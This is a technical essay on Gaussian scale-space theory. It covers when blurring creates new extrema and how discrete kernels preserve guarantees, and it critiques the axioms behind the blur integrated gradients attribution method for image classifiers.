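At σ = 0.73 this curve has a maximum at the centre, a dip at x ≈ 0.17 and another maximum at x ≈ 0.57. The same holds for the other two corners, so the image has four bright spots, including one at the centre, where the original was black. At σ = 0.7391 each outer maximum meets the saddle point between it and the centre, and all six points vanish. The central spot is the only maximum at every larger σ.

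The fourth spot barely stands out while the others exist. At σ = 0.73 its brightness is 0.1169, compared with 0.1168 at the saddle points around it and 0.1173 at the outer peaks. It is only about 0.05% brighter than its surroundings. Even at σ = 0.7391 the difference is only about 0.2%, or half a step on the scale of 256 grey levels that most image files use.

One can defend this spot as a faithful summary of the three dots, since any heavy blur turns them into a single patch of light around the centre, just as it turns two dots on a line into one hill between them. But the new spot in the triangle appears while the original three still exist, whereas the new hill on the line appears only when the original two merge.

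When the dots are exactly symmetric, the number of maxima rises from three to four, but the minimum at the centre disappears, so the total number of extrema stays at four. If one dot is slightly out of place, the minimum first vanishes together with a saddle point, leaving three extrema. The new maximum then appears together with another saddle point, which brings the total back to four. Carreira-Perpiñán and Williams found that the fourth spot still appears after very small changes to the dots' positions or strengths, but that slightly larger changes, still very small, prevent it.

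Larger patterns of dots can produce many extra maxima. In numerical experiments, dots at every point of a triangular lattice produced no extra maxima. The physicist David MacKay then left some of the points empty, so that the rest formed connected hexagons, and got close to five maxima for every three dots.

### The moment of creation

A short formula captures what happens near the point where a new pair appears:

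L(x, y, t) = x³ − 6xy² − 3xt + y² + t.

It solves the diffusion equation, because L_xx = 6x and L_yy = 2 − 12x, and half their sum equals ∂L/∂t = −3x + 1. On the line y = 0, the slope in y is zero and the slope in x is 3x² − 3t. Before the event (t < 0), the slope in x is positive all along this line, so there is no extremum near the origin. After the event (t > 0), the slope in x is zero at x = √t, which is a minimum, and at x = −√t, which is a saddle point. At t = 0.01, for example, the minimum is at x = 0.1 with brightness 0.008, and the saddle point is at x = −0.1 with brightness 0.012.

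The new minimum also satisfies non-enhancement, since its brightness, t − 2t^(3/2), rises from 0 at t = 0 to 1/54 at t = 1/36. At t = 1/36, the minimum meets two other saddle points and stops being a minimum. Reversing all signs gives the same result for a bright spot.

In the one-dimensional example x³ + 3xt, the term in t had the opposite sign, so the two extrema could only merge. The sign differs here because of the term −6xy², which makes the curvature across the x-axis depend on the position along it. Sideways diffusion therefore lowers the brightness at some points of the axis and raises it at others. The ramp between the mountains likewise sinks because the ground beside it is lower.

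Lindeberg, in *Behaviour of image structures in scale-space*, turned this into a general condition. Suppose a pair appears or disappears at some point, and rotate the axes so that L_xx and L_xy are zero there. To leading order, the slope along x near that point is

L_x ≈ ½L_xxx x² + ½(L_xxx + L_xyy) t,

where the second term follows from the diffusion equation. Setting the slope to zero gives x² = −t(L_xxx + L_xyy)/L_xxx. If L_xxx and L_xxx + L_xyy have the same sign, solutions exist only before the event, and a pair disappears. If the signs differ, solutions exist only afterwards, and a pair is created. In the formula above, L_xxx = 6 and L_xyy = −12, so the signs differ. In one dimension L_xyy does not exist, the two quantities are equal, and creation is impossible.

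### Generic but rare

In 1995 James Damon proved that these creations are generic, meaning that a small change to the picture shifts a creation slightly in position and scale but does not remove it. Kuijper and Florack (2001), in *The relevance of non-generic events in scale space models*, explain that one should therefore expect creations in typical images and not blame them on noise or numerical errors. Damon also showed that the only generic events are an extremum and a saddle point vanishing together or appearing together. Every more complicated event, such as the one at the centre of the perfect triangle, is a combination of these two.

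A generic event can still be rare. Lindeberg's condition for a creation gives a first estimate of how rare. In a plane with coordinates L_xxx and L_xyy, the condition holds in two opposite 45-degree wedges, which together cover a quarter of the plane. Kuijper and Florack conclude that a quarter of all events would be creations if the two derivatives were uncorrelated, but they report that the share in real images is much smaller.

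In *On the Behaviour of Critical Points under Gaussian Blurring*, Florack and Kuijper took a 64 × 64 pixel section of a brain scan, blurred with σ = 4, and computed at each pixel the sign of a quantity that is positive at creations and negative at annihilations. The quantity was positive at about 9% of the pixels. An event at one of those pixels would be a creation, but most pixels have no event.

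Part of the explanation is that a creation needs nearly level ground in one direction. If we add a slope εy to the formula of the previous section, Kuijper and Florack's bound shows that no pair appears once ε exceeds √6/32, or about 0.08. Created pairs also tend to be short-lived. Their maximum lifetime, in the units of t used here, is

−L_xxx L_yy² / (L_xyy² (L_xxx + L_xyy)),

which gives the 1/36 found above. The lifetime grows with the square of L_yy, the curvature across the axis, so creations last longest in narrow, elongated structures such as the ridge.

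Coarse steps in t can also miss a short-lived creation, which may partly explain why creations seem rare. Kuijper and Florack followed all extrema and saddle points of a simulated brain scan through 161 finely spaced levels of blur and found several creations, even though the image had only seven extrema at the first level. In some cases the two new points later met and vanished, so their paths formed a closed loop unconnected to any extremum or saddle point of the original image. The maximum on the lower of Lifshitz and Pizer's mountains belongs to such a loop and lasts over a relatively large range of scales. These studies examined single images, mostly medical ones, so we cannot infer from them how often creations occur in the everyday photographs used to test classifiers.

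### The overall decline with scale

Despite these exceptions, blurring removes far more extrema than it creates. Lindeberg calculated the average for one-dimensional white noise, in which neighbouring values are unrelated. The expected number of maxima per unit of length is

(1/2π) · √(3/2) · t^(−1/2) ≈ 0.195/σ,

or about one maximum for every 5σ. He found the same dependence on t for noise with more of its strength in coarse patterns. For two-dimensional noise he relied on simulations, in which the number of extrema per unit of area fell roughly as 1/t at coarse scales. Doubling σ then leaves about a quarter of them. This fits a simple argument about units: if σ is the only length that matters, the typical distance between extrema must be proportional to it.

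Averages over noise are a poor guide to any particular picture. Chen and Edelsbrunner blurred a photo of galaxies and found that the number of extrema did not fall steadily. They therefore weighted each feature by its persistence, which for a peak is its height above the saddle point that connects it to a higher peak. To combine these values, they raised each one to a power p, added the results and took the p-th root. In their example, the combined value did fall steadily. They proved that for p > 4.56 this total is at most C/t, where C does not depend on t.

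Their theorem treats the picture as a patch on an otherwise empty plane. A large p gives strong features most of the weight, so the bound is more informative about deep gaps and tall peaks than about faint ripples. Under this bound, blurring can create a strong feature, as in the bridge example, but the combined strength of all features must shrink as t grows.

### More room in higher dimensions

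The triangle has counterparts in every higher dimension. In three dimensions, blurring four equal dots at the corners of a regular tetrahedron creates a fifth maximum at the centre. With the corners at distance 1 from the centre, the equations of Carreira-Perpiñán and Williams give five maxima for σ between 0.577 and 0.644, a range about twice as wide as for the triangle. This case is relevant to medical scans that record a whole volume.

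Edelsbrunner, Fasy and Rote, in *Add Isotropic Gaussian Kernels at Own Risk*, studied the general case of n + 1 dots in n dimensions. They kept the blur fixed while enlarging the arrangement of dots, and found that the range of sizes with an extra maximum grew like the square root of n. They also obtained many extra maxima by combining several triangles in separate dimensions. Two triangles, for example, give nine dots in four dimensions, and the blurred result can have sixteen maxima. In Kuijper and Florack's estimate, the expected share of creations also rises with the number of dimensions, from a quarter in two dimensions to 30% in three, and approaches a half. Ordinary photographs have two dimensions, the fewest in which the problem occurs, and it is mildest there.

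### What a guarantee for photographs can promise

Non-enhancement is the guarantee that remains for photographs, and it also applies to extrema that blurring creates. A new maximum starts at the same place and brightness as its saddle point, so it does not stand out at first. From then on its brightness falls, and it becomes visible only because its surroundings darken faster.

This limit on brightness does not restrict the number of extrema or the contrast between them. Therefore, if features are local extrema, as Xu and colleagues assume, their statement that features are only destroyed as t grows is false for photographs. Blurring a dumbbell adds no light to the photo, but it can split one connected object into two separate spots. A network that has learned to recognise pairs of round lamps could respond to these spots, which would affect the attributions. This is most likely to happen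 where a thin structure connects broader ones, such as a wire between two lamps or a stem between two flowers.

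## Pixel grids: which guarantees survive in a digital image

A row of eight pixels with the brightness values 1, 1, 1, 3, 0, 2, 2, 2 has one local maximum, the 3, and one local minimum, the 0. Replacing each pixel with the average of itself and its two neighbours gives 3, 5, 4, 5, 4, 6 (without the end pixels, and multiplied by 3 to avoid fractions), which has two maxima and two minima. If the middle pixel counts double, so that the weights are ¼, ½ and ¼, the result multiplied by 4 is 4, 6, 7, 5, 6, 8, which has one maximum and one minimum, as in the original row.

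Both operations average neighbouring pixels with positive weights, but only one adds extrema. The theorems in the previous two sections concern images defined at every point of a line or plane, so they don't establish which weights avoid adding extrema on a grid.

### Kernels that add no extrema to a row of pixels

In *Scale-Space for Discrete Signals* (1990), Lindeberg classified all kernels that never add an extremum to any row of pixels. The simplest has two positive weights that add up to one. In a graph of the row, each new value lies on the straight line between two neighbouring old values, so the new graph can't have more peaks and troughs than the old one. Applying several such kernels in succession can't add any either. Lindeberg showed that every finite kernel that never adds an extremum is equivalent to such a succession, apart from shifts and changes of overall brightness. For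 example, averaging neighbouring pairs twice gives the weights ¼, ½, ¼. For three positive weights a, b and c, the condition is b² ≥ 4ac. Equal weights don't meet it, so averaging three pixels equally can add an extremum.

The three-pixel average fails because, like the moving average of stripes described earlier, it can exchange light and dark. It reverses a row of alternating light and dark pixels and reduces the contrast to a third. If only part of a row alternates, as in the example, extra extrema can appear where the reversed part meets its surroundings.

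Moving averages also fail if they are more than two pixels wide, as Lindeberg (1991) notes in *Discrete Scale-Space Theory and the Scale-Space Primal Sketch*. Such averages are still used and called blur. For example, the software package attribench, which benchmarks attribution methods, masks pixels with a copy of the image made with OpenCV's "blur" function, which computes a moving average.

### The discrete Gaussian kernel

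To smooth a row gradually, we can replace the second derivative in the diffusion equation with differences between neighbouring pixels:

∂L(x, t)/∂t = ½ (L(x − 1, t) − 2L(x, t) + L(x + 1, t)).

In a step of length h, each pixel keeps a fraction 1 − h of its value and passes a fraction h/2 to each neighbour. The step is therefore a kernel with weights h/2, 1 − h, h/2, and the condition b² ≥ 4ac becomes h ≤ ½. Of the two kernels in the opening example, the weights ¼, ½, ¼ are a step of h = ½, the longest that meets the condition, and the moving average is a step of h = ⅔, which is too long.

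The exact solution follows from dividing t into N steps of length t/N and letting N grow. Write z for a move of one pixel to the right and 1/z for a move to the left. One step is then

1 + (t/N) · ((z + 1/z)/2 − 1),

and N steps are the N-th power of this expression, which approaches

e^(−t) · e^(tz/2) · e^(t/(2z)).

The coefficient of zⁿ is the share of light that ends up n pixels to the right of where it started. Multiplying out the series for the last two exponentials gives, for n ≥ 0,

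T(n, t) = e^(−t) Iₙ(t), with Iₙ(t) = Σₖ (t/2)^(2k+n) / (k! (k + n)!),

where k runs from 0 to infinity. The weights to the left are the same. Mathematicians call Iₙ a modified Bessel function, and T is the discrete Gaussian kernel. At t = 1 its weights are 0.466 in the middle, then 0.208, 0.050 and 0.008 on either side.

The exponents in the derivation are proportional to t, so the kernels have the semigroup property. Each of the N short steps has variance t/N, so the whole kernel has variance exactly t. Lindeberg proved that, up to a rescaling of t, this is the only symmetric family of kernels on a row of pixels that has the semigroup property, keeps overall brightness constant and never adds an extremum.

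### Non-enhancement on a square grid

On a two-dimensional grid, as on the plane, no useful linear blur can rule out new extrema, because the example of two hills and a narrow ridge also works with pixels. Lindeberg therefore required non-enhancement, and counted a pixel as a local maximum if it is at least as bright as each of its eight neighbours. Together with symmetry, continuity and the semigroup property, this condition holds for every image if and only if, up to the units of t,

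∂L/∂t = ((1 − γ)/2) · Σ(L_side − L) + (γ/4) · Σ(L_diag − L), with 0 ≤ γ ≤ 1.

The first sum covers the four pixels that share a side with the current one, and the second covers the four diagonal neighbours.

This equation prevents enhancement. At a local maximum, no neighbour is brighter, so none of the differences in the sums is positive. Their weights are never negative, so the right-hand side is zero or less and the maximum cannot get brighter. At a local minimum the signs reverse, so the minimum cannot get darker. *Scale-Space for N-Dimensional Discrete Signals* (Lindeberg, 1994) extends the argument to grids of any dimension.

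For the converse, Lindeberg used test images like those in the continuous proof to show that only the pixel itself and its eight neighbours can influence how a pixel's brightness changes. In a flat block of three by three pixels, the central pixel counts as both a maximum and a minimum, so its brightness must not change, whatever surrounds the block. The weights of the pixel and its neighbours must therefore sum to zero.

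The grid theorem leaves γ free, so it does not single out one kernel as the continuous theorem does. With γ = 0, the solution is the discrete Gaussian applied along the rows and then along the columns. With γ = 1, brightness spreads only diagonally, so a chequerboard pattern remains however much the image is blurred. Lindeberg recommends values up to ½ and finds that ⅓ makes the blur most nearly equal in all directions at coarse scales. If a local maximum is defined by comparison with only its four side neighbours, γ must be zero.

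### Sampled, integrated and discrete Gaussians

A common shortcut is to evaluate the ordinary Gaussian at the pixel positions and use the results as weights. Another is to integrate it over the width of each pixel. Both are good approximations for strong blur, but not for weak blur. The variances below are for a single row, after rescaling the sampled weights to sum to one.

| Kernel | Variance at t = 0.1 | Variance at t = 0.25 | Variance at t = 1 | Semigroup property |
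|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete Gaussian | 0.100 | 0.250 | 1.000 | yes |
| Sampled Gaussian | 0.013 | 0.215 | 1.000 | no |
| Integrated Gaussian | 0.114 | 0.325 | 1.083 | no |

At t = 0.1, almost the whole Gaussian fits inside the middle pixel, and sampling it at the centres of the neighbouring pixels misses most of the light that should reach them. Without rescaling, the sampled weights add up to 1.28, which brightens the whole row by 28%. Integrating the Gaussian over each pixel preserves the brightness, but adds about 1/12 to the variance at all but the weakest blurs.

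The sampled Gaussian also lacks the semigroup property. Two blurs of t = 0.25 have a combined variance of 0.43, while a single blur of t = 0.5 has 0.50. This weakens the guarantee against new extrema. Lindeberg proved that blurring the original row with the sampled Gaussian never adds an extremum. Between two blurred versions, at t₁ and a larger t₂, the guarantee holds only if t₂/t₁ is an odd whole number. When t increases gradually, as on an attribution path, the ratio from one image to the next is usually slightly above one, so the guarantee does not apply.

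Non-enhancement can also fail. Take two pixels of brightness 1 with a black pixel between them, on a black background, and blur the row with the sampled Gaussian. At t = 0.9 the middle pixel has brightness 0.4826 and the pixels beside it 0.4661, so the middle is a local maximum. By t = 1 it has brightened to 0.4839. The continuous Gaussian curve through these values still has a dip in the middle at t = 0.9, with a peak about half a pixel to each side, and non-enhancement allows a dip to brighten. The grid has no pixels at the peaks, so the dip looks like a maximum. With the discrete Gaussian, the middle pixel brightens only while its neighbours are brighter, until t ≈ 1.55.

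The violation is small, about 0.3% of the pixel's brightness. Lindeberg (2023) reports in *Discrete approximations of Gaussian smoothing and Gaussian derivatives* that the sampled Gaussian is a very good approximation once σ exceeds roughly 0.75 to 1 pixel. Below that, the discrete Gaussian is clearly better. A path that ends at the original photo must pass through these smaller values of σ, and Lindeberg observes that deep networks often rely on very fine texture. He adds that the approximations are practical because common deep-learning software such as PyTorch lacks built-in Bessel functions that would let a network learn the amount of blur.

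### Cut-offs, borders and colours

The Gaussian and its discrete counterpart both have infinitely many weights, so software has to truncate them. The error in any pixel is at most about the omitted weight times the largest brightness value in the image, and keeping more weights can make it as small as needed. But a truncated kernel may no longer be safe in Lindeberg's sense. For example, a sampled Gaussian with σ = 3 pixels, cut off nine pixels from the centre, reverses a pattern of alternating black and white columns, as the moving average does. The reversed pattern has 0.08% of the original contrast, or a fifth of one grey level in an ordinary image file. A person would not see it, but a network that receives unrounded numbers still gets it as input.

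Image borders can have much larger effects. Near the edge of a photo, part of the kernel falls outside the image, and the software must fill in the missing pixels. If it fills them with black, strong blur adds a dark frame to a plain white photo, reducing the brightness to about half at the edges and about a quarter at the corners, even though the kernel itself is safe. Mirroring the photo at its edges avoids this. Every filled-in neighbour of an edge pixel is then a copy of that pixel or of one of its real neighbours, so the short proof of non-enhancement still works.

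The border rule also determines where the path starts. As t grows, the photo approaches black with black borders, its average colour with mirrored borders, and the average of its four corner pixels if the software repeats the edge pixels outward. Lindeberg regards all such rules as makeshift because none can supply the missing data. He suggests moving the camera to record a wider view, but that is not possible for an existing photo.

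Colour raises a different problem, because Xu and colleagues state the causality axiom only for greyscale images. Blurring the red, green and blue channels separately preserves non-enhancement in each channel and in any fixed weighted sum of them, such as overall brightness, but doesn't guarantee it for other combinations. For example, if the left half of a picture is pure red and the right half pure green, blurring creates no peak in either channel, but a dark yellow band appears along the boundary, where both channels have intermediate values. A network that responds to yellow could detect a stripe that was not in the original picture.

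### The theorem and the code behind BlurIG

Xu and colleagues cite "Theorem 3.2" of Lindeberg's 1990 paper for their claim that only the Gaussian kernel satisfies the axioms, but the theorems in the preprint of that paper are numbered 1 to 8. They probably meant Theorem 7, because it has the same conditions as their proposition, including the two mirror symmetries, and Lindeberg's 1991 thesis refers to its version of this result as Theorem 3.2 in one place.

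The theorem's conclusion is the equation with the free number γ, not a Gaussian. However, Xu and colleagues define their blurred images with a sampled Gaussian, which does not satisfy the equation for any γ. The theorem therefore supports a slightly different method, in which the discrete Gaussian generates the path. Replacing the sampled Gaussian with the discrete one would be easy and would change little for σ well above one pixel.

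The public code may differ from the formula in other ways. Xu and colleagues link to PAIR's *Saliency Library* for their code. The library's documentation explains how to compute and display attribution maps but does not specify the blur kernel, its cut-off or the border rule. Anyone who wants to know which guarantees apply to a particular map has to look up these settings in the source code.

### Kernels derived from a camera

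Blur also arises naturally when a camera zooms out and fine detail becomes too small to record. In October 2026 Shocher, in *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling*, derived kernels from this process. Every camera turns a point of light into a small patch, called its point spread function. To predict the photo after zooming out, Shocher's method removes the camera's blur as far as possible, shrinks the scene and applies the same blur again. If the camera multiplies a pattern of frequency ω by ĥ(ω), and the new photo is s times the size of the old one, the kernel multiplies the pattern by

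ĥ(ω/s) / ĥ(ω).

These kernels keep linearity and shift invariance. The semigroup property now means that reducing a photo to half its size twice gives the same result as reducing it once to a quarter. Shocher does not require all kernels to have the same shape, and he also gives up causality, so a reduced photo may contain enhanced extrema.

If the camera's own blur were Gaussian with variance v, the kernel would be a Gaussian with variance v(1/s² − 1), and all the classical axioms would hold. No real lens has exactly this blur, because a lens of finite width removes all frequencies above some limit, while a Gaussian only weakens them. But a Gaussian with σ = 1 pixel leaves just 0.7% of the contrast of the finest pattern the grid can hold. In tests with photos from two cameras, Shocher's kernels predicted zoomed-out images only 0.2 to 0.6 decibels more accurately than the usual method of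 stretching one kernel.

A path built from these kernels might look more like a classifier's training photographs, but it would lose the guarantee of non-enhancement. Shocher tested the kernels on tasks such as enlarging and classifying images, not on attribution. His results do apply to resizing a photo to fit the network, which is often done before an explanation is computed. When he reduced 50 image sections from 2,047 to 255 pixels with standard software, some of the classifier's top labels depended on whether he resized them in one step or several.

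## From the axioms to an explanation method: blur integrated gradients

The theorems about blurring do not involve classifiers, so to build an explanation method on them, Xu and colleagues had to add premises about what an explanation is, which features a network responds to, and how to divide a score among pixels.

### The argument

Xu and colleagues start from the idea that every explanation compares the input with some changed version of it. They refer to the philosopher David Lewis, according to whom "A caused B" implies that B would not have happened without A. A map that attributes the label "goldfinch" to the beak therefore relies, explicitly or implicitly, on a comparison with images that have a different beak or none.

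The next premise is that the change must only destroy information. Otherwise the score may fall because "a different object is detected".

To rule this out, Xu and colleagues equate visual features with local extrema and rely on the causality axiom. This axiom and the others together lead them to Gaussian blur.

The scale-space axioms determine which images to show the network, but not how to turn its responses into one number per pixel. For that step, "Attribution in Scale and Space" relies on a claim that only path methods satisfy four axioms of fair division, including completeness. Inserting the blurred images into the path formula gives blur integrated gradients (BlurIG).

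Another argument for blur is that an explanation should change something people can recognise, such as the edges, blobs and textures that filters built from Gaussians and their Laplacians detect. Xu and colleagues also cite evidence that human sight and hearing use similar filters. This argument is a reason to prefer blur even if blurring sometimes produces artifacts, but it does not support the claim that blurring never does.

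### Computing the attributions

Let T be the largest amount of blur. The path runs from t = T down to t = 0, so

BlurIG(x, y) = −∫₀ᵀ (∂F/∂L(x, y, t)) · (∂L(x, y, t)/∂t) dt.

The minus sign is there because the image gets sharper along the path, while the derivative describes what happens as it gets blurrier. A program approximates the integral in four steps:

1. Choose T and a series of blur levels from T down to 0.
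2. Blur the photo to each level, run the classifier on the result, and compute the gradient of the score with respect to every pixel of that blurred image.
3. Subtract each blurred image from the next sharper one to get the change in every pixel.
4. Multiply each change by the gradient at the same pixel, and add up the products over all levels.

Xu and colleagues write the scale parameter as α and the kernel as (1/πα) · e^(−(x² + y²)/α). In terms of the kernel g used so far, α = 2t = 2σ². They call α the variance, which is correct for both axes together, but each axis has variance t. One of their figures shows partial sums for a jackfruit at α = 6.45, 3.3 and 0.3. If α means the same there as in the formula, these are weak blurs of σ = 1.8, 1.3 and 0.4 pixels.

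Their printed sum also lacks the minus sign, so a literal implementation would reverse the sign of every attribution.

### Attribution by scale

The diffusion equation lets us replace the change in t with a filter. Since ∂L/∂t = ½∇²L and L = g ∗ z, and since differentiation commutes with convolution,

BlurIG(x, y) = −½ ∫₀ᵀ (∂F/∂L) · ((∇²g) ∗ z) dt, with ∇²g = ((x² + y² − 2t)/t²) · g.

The kernel ∇²g is the Laplacian of the Gaussian. Its weights are negative within √(2t) of the centre, positive further out, and sum to zero. It therefore gives no response where the image is uniform or slopes evenly, and a strong response at spots and edges about as wide as the blur.

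Each term of the integral belongs to one pixel and one blur level. At that level, the gradient shows where in the image the network is sensitive, and the filter selects the detail that is changing. For a pattern of frequency ω, the filter's strength is proportional to ω²e^(−ω²t/2), which is greatest at ω = √(2/t), or a period of about 4.4σ. At σ = 1 the filter responds most to patterns that repeat every 4 or 5 pixels, and at σ = 5 to those that repeat every 22 pixels. Adding the terms over all levels gives the usual map, but the levels can also be kept separate to give a series of maps from coarse to fine.

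We can also add up the terms over all pixels between two blur levels. Completeness holds on every stretch of a path, so the sum equals the difference between the scores of the two blurred images. We can therefore find the scale at which a network recognises an object without computing gradients, by blurring the photo step by step and recording the score.

However, blurring separates scales only loosely. Stripes with a period of 20 pixels have 17% of their contrast at σ = 6 and 64% at σ = 3, so they regain the remaining 36 percentage points below σ = 3. Stripes with a period of 5 pixels regain practically all of their contrast below σ = 3. Credit that arises at weak blur may therefore belong to fine detail or to coarse features that are still gaining contrast.

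The filter also affects which parts of an object get credit. Pixels deep inside a large uniform area do not change until the blur is wide enough to reach the area's edges, and a pixel gets no credit while its value stays the same, whatever its gradient. This may be why Xu and colleagues found that BlurIG favours shape while IG favours colour.

### A ring of four pixels

An image of four pixels in a ring is small enough to work out by hand. Pixel 1 has brightness 4 and the others are black, so the input is (4, 0, 0, 0). Pixel 1 touches pixels 2 and 4, and pixel 3 lies opposite. Blurring with the discrete Gaussian gives

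((1 + u)², 1 − u², (1 − u)², 1 − u²), with u = e^(−t).

At u = 1 this is the input, and as u falls to 0 it approaches the uniform grey (1, 1, 1, 1).

Let the score be F = z₁z₂, the product of the first two pixels. The gradient for pixel 1 is z₂, and the gradient for pixel 2 is z₁. BlurIG follows u from 0 to 1:

Pixel 1: ∫₀¹ (1 − u²) · 2(1 + u) du = 11/6

Pixel 2: ∫₀¹ (1 + u)² · (−2u) du = −17/6

IG with the same grey baseline follows the straight line on which z₁ rises from 1 to 4 while z₂ falls from 1 to 0. It gives pixel 1 a credit of 3 · ½ = 3/2 and pixel 2 a credit of −1 · 5/2 = −5/2. Both pairs of credits add up to −1, because the score falls from 1 for the grey ring to 0 for the input.

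BlurIG attributes more to pixel 1 because pixel 2 stays brighter for longer on the blur path. When z₁ is 2.25, z₂ is 0.75 on the blur path and 0.58 on the straight one, so each further increase in z₁ adds more to the product on the blur path. The difference of ⅓ is the area between the two paths in a graph of z₂ against z₁.

The two methods agree when the score is linear. If F = 2z₁ + z₂, the gradients are 2 and 1 everywhere, so only the total change in each pixel matters. Both methods give the first pixel 2 · 3 = 6 and the second 1 · (−1) = −1. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) extends this to every score that is a sum of separate functions of single pixels. With fixed endpoints, changing the path can only move credit between pixels that interact, meaning that the brightness of one changes the effect of another. Image classifiers contain many such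 interactions, but for a given baseline, the scale-space axioms can affect only how a method divides the credit for them.

### The baseline that remains

In BlurIG, the most blurred image takes the baseline's place, because completeness makes the attributions sum to F(z) − F(L(·, T)). Xu and colleagues require this image to be "information-less", as they also describe IG's baseline. They still list the absence of a baseline as one of BlurIG's advantages, since IG's explanations depend heavily on which baseline is chosen.

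Other sources treat the fully blurred image as a baseline without qualification. *IG2* (2024) describes BlurIG as a path from the input to "the baseline of a totally blurred explicand", where the explicand is the input to be explained. Google Cloud lets users choose a blurred baseline for a straight path and set σ, and its documentation names BlurIG as the motivation. In the ring, with enough blur, this option would give the same values as IG, 3/2 and −5/2.

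BlurIG removes the choice of a baseline colour, because the colour comes from the photo, but the amount of blur and the border rule must still be chosen. Kavak and Wachinger start the path at σ = 50 pixels, whereas *FRInGe* (2026) starts it at σ = 10. A pattern with a period of 100 pixels keeps 82% of its contrast at σ = 10 but less than 1% at σ = 50. A baseline at σ = 10 therefore contains most of the pattern, and restoring the rest may add little to the pattern's attribution.

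Kavak and Wachinger also fill the area outside the photo with black, which darkens the borders of their baseline. This artificial darkening disappears along the path from the baseline to the photo, and pixels near the border can receive credit for the change.

Mirrored borders avoid the shadow, but blurring still never removes the photo's average colour. A uniformly yellow picture looks the same at every blur level, so every attribution is zero even if the network classifies it with high confidence. BlurIG therefore can't attribute a prediction to the overall colour, much as integrated gradients with a black baseline can't attribute one to black pixels.

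A network's response to such a baseline is also uncertain. Sarpong and Commey draw a blurred baseline inside the range of the training data and a zero baseline outside it. This is plausible for slight blur, but heavy blur produces a uniform grey rectangle, which is rare in a training set of photographs.

### From extrema to features

Blurring can create new extrema in two dimensions, which leaves a gap in the argument that it creates no new features because it creates no new extrema. Even if blurring never created extrema, the claim that it creates no new features would be doubtful.

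A plain edge has no local extremum of brightness, which is the usual objection to non-enhancement, but the axiom still applies to a filter's response to the edge. Let k be any fixed linear filter, such as one that responds to vertical edges. Filtering and blurring can be done in either order, so the response k ∗ L obeys the diffusion equation just as L does. Its local maxima therefore never get stronger as t increases. The first layer of a convolutional network computes responses of this kind, so non-enhancement covers the edges that this layer detects.

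The reply works only up to the first non-linear step, because later layers respond to combinations of pixels. In the ring, the score z₁z₂ acts as a detector of two bright pixels side by side. The score is 0 for the input, which has a single bright pixel, and 1 for the grey ring. Halfway along the path, at u = ½, the first two pixels have brightness 2.25 and 0.75, so the score is 1.69. Pixel 1 is the only local maximum throughout and gets steadily darker as the blur increases, so the images satisfy both non-creation and non-enhancement. Yet the score is highest for an intermediate image, in which blurring has spread the dot into a bar.

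The gap remains if the argument is about information instead of features. Exact Gaussian blur weakens frequencies without removing any, so if nothing is rounded, one could in principle reconstruct the photo from any blurred version. A blurred photo cannot contain more information about the scene than the original, but neither can a photo with black squares added at fixed positions, and ResNet-50 classified a flatworm with black squares as a crossword puzzle. The argument works only if "information" means whatever the network responds to, and none of the scale-space theorems are about that.

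### Less structure can suit another label

Labels are not ranked by how much structure they require. A lemon without its texture looks rather like a ping-pong ball, which is one of the labels Xu and colleagues report for blurred lemons.

Blurring can change the attributions for "lemon" even if the evidence for "lemon" stays the same. Xu and colleagues define F as a number between 0 and 1, which for an ImageNet classifier is a probability. The network computes it from raw scores, called logits, by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Suppose "lemon" has a logit of 2 and its only competitor, "ping-pong ball", has 0. The probability of "lemon" is 88%. If blurring raises the competitor to 3 and leaves "lemon" at 2, the probability falls to 27%. BlurIG distributes this difference among the pixels as evidence for a lemon.

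By Xu and colleagues' own standard, this looks like an artifact, since the score changes because the network detects a different object. They interpret such labels more favourably, as a sign that the blur path is natural. One can defend the resulting map as an explanation of why the network chose "lemon" over "ping-pong ball", because texture is what distinguishes them. But that is a narrower explanation than one showing which parts of the photo count as evidence for a lemon.

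Kavak and Wachinger explain the logit instead of the probability, which removes the effect of competing labels. This doesn't help when the label being explained itself suits smooth images. For a photo of a ping-pong ball with printed lettering, moderate blur could raise the "ping-pong ball" logit, and the lettering would receive negative credit.

### Smoothness and the number of steps

Continuity in t matters less to the argument. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, require a path to be continuous and piecewise smooth. For a suitable score, this ensures that the integral exists and completeness holds. Gaussian blur meets this requirement, but so does IG's straight-line path.

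A coarse-to-fine path can be smooth without the scale-space axioms. Kim and colleagues use singular value decomposition to break the difference between the baseline and the photo into components, then add the largest components first. Adding each one abruptly would make the path jump, which is bad for numerical integration, so they fade the components in on overlapping schedules. If all the schedules overlap completely, the path becomes the straight line from baseline to photo.

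A smooth path also doesn't help if the score has a kink at every point on the path. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example F = max(z₁, z₂) on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The two pixels are always equal, so the partial derivatives don't exist anywhere on the path. In the ring, pixels 2 and 4 are equal at every blur level, so the score max(z₂, z₄) has no BlurIG attribution either. Software will still return numbers, but they depend on how it treats ties.

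The spacing of the blur levels matters more in practice. The published sum uses equal steps in α. With 100 steps and a largest blur of σ = 50, t grows by 25 per step, so the sum starts at an image with σ = 5 and never evaluates the gradient at the sharp photo. A network that recognises a dog breed by its fur would receive no image in which the fur is visible. Equal steps in σ would provide an image at every half pixel of blur. Both spacings approximate the same integral, but their 100-term sums can differ greatly.

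Users of IG check whether they have taken enough steps by comparing the sum of the attributions with the difference in score. On a curved path, this check can miss an error. Suppose we approximate the path in the ring with only three images, at u = 0, ½ and 1, and multiply each change by the average of the gradients at both ends of the step, as Kavak and Wachinger do. Pixel 1 gets 7/4 and pixel 2 gets −11/4. These add up to exactly −1, but each pixel's attribution lies between its IG and BlurIG values. With a single step, the total is still exact, and the attributions are those of IG. It is safer to double the number of levels and see whether the map changes.

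### The uniqueness claim for path methods

Path methods come from the problem of sharing costs. Suppose several towns build a waterworks together, town i needs an amount zᵢ of water, and F(z) is the total cost. A path method raises the demands gradually from zero to their final values and charges each town for the cost added by the increases in its own demand. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) applied these methods to attribution several years before IG.

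Eric Friedman proved in 2004 that three axioms lead to methods of this type. Completeness requires the shares to add up to the total cost. Linearity requires that when two cost functions are added, each town's shares are added too. The dummy axiom requires that a town pay nothing if its demand never affects the cost. Xu and colleagues add affine scale invariance, which requires the attributions to stay the same when the unit or zero point of one variable changes and the score function is adjusted to match. They cite Friedman for the claim that only path methods satisfy all four axioms.

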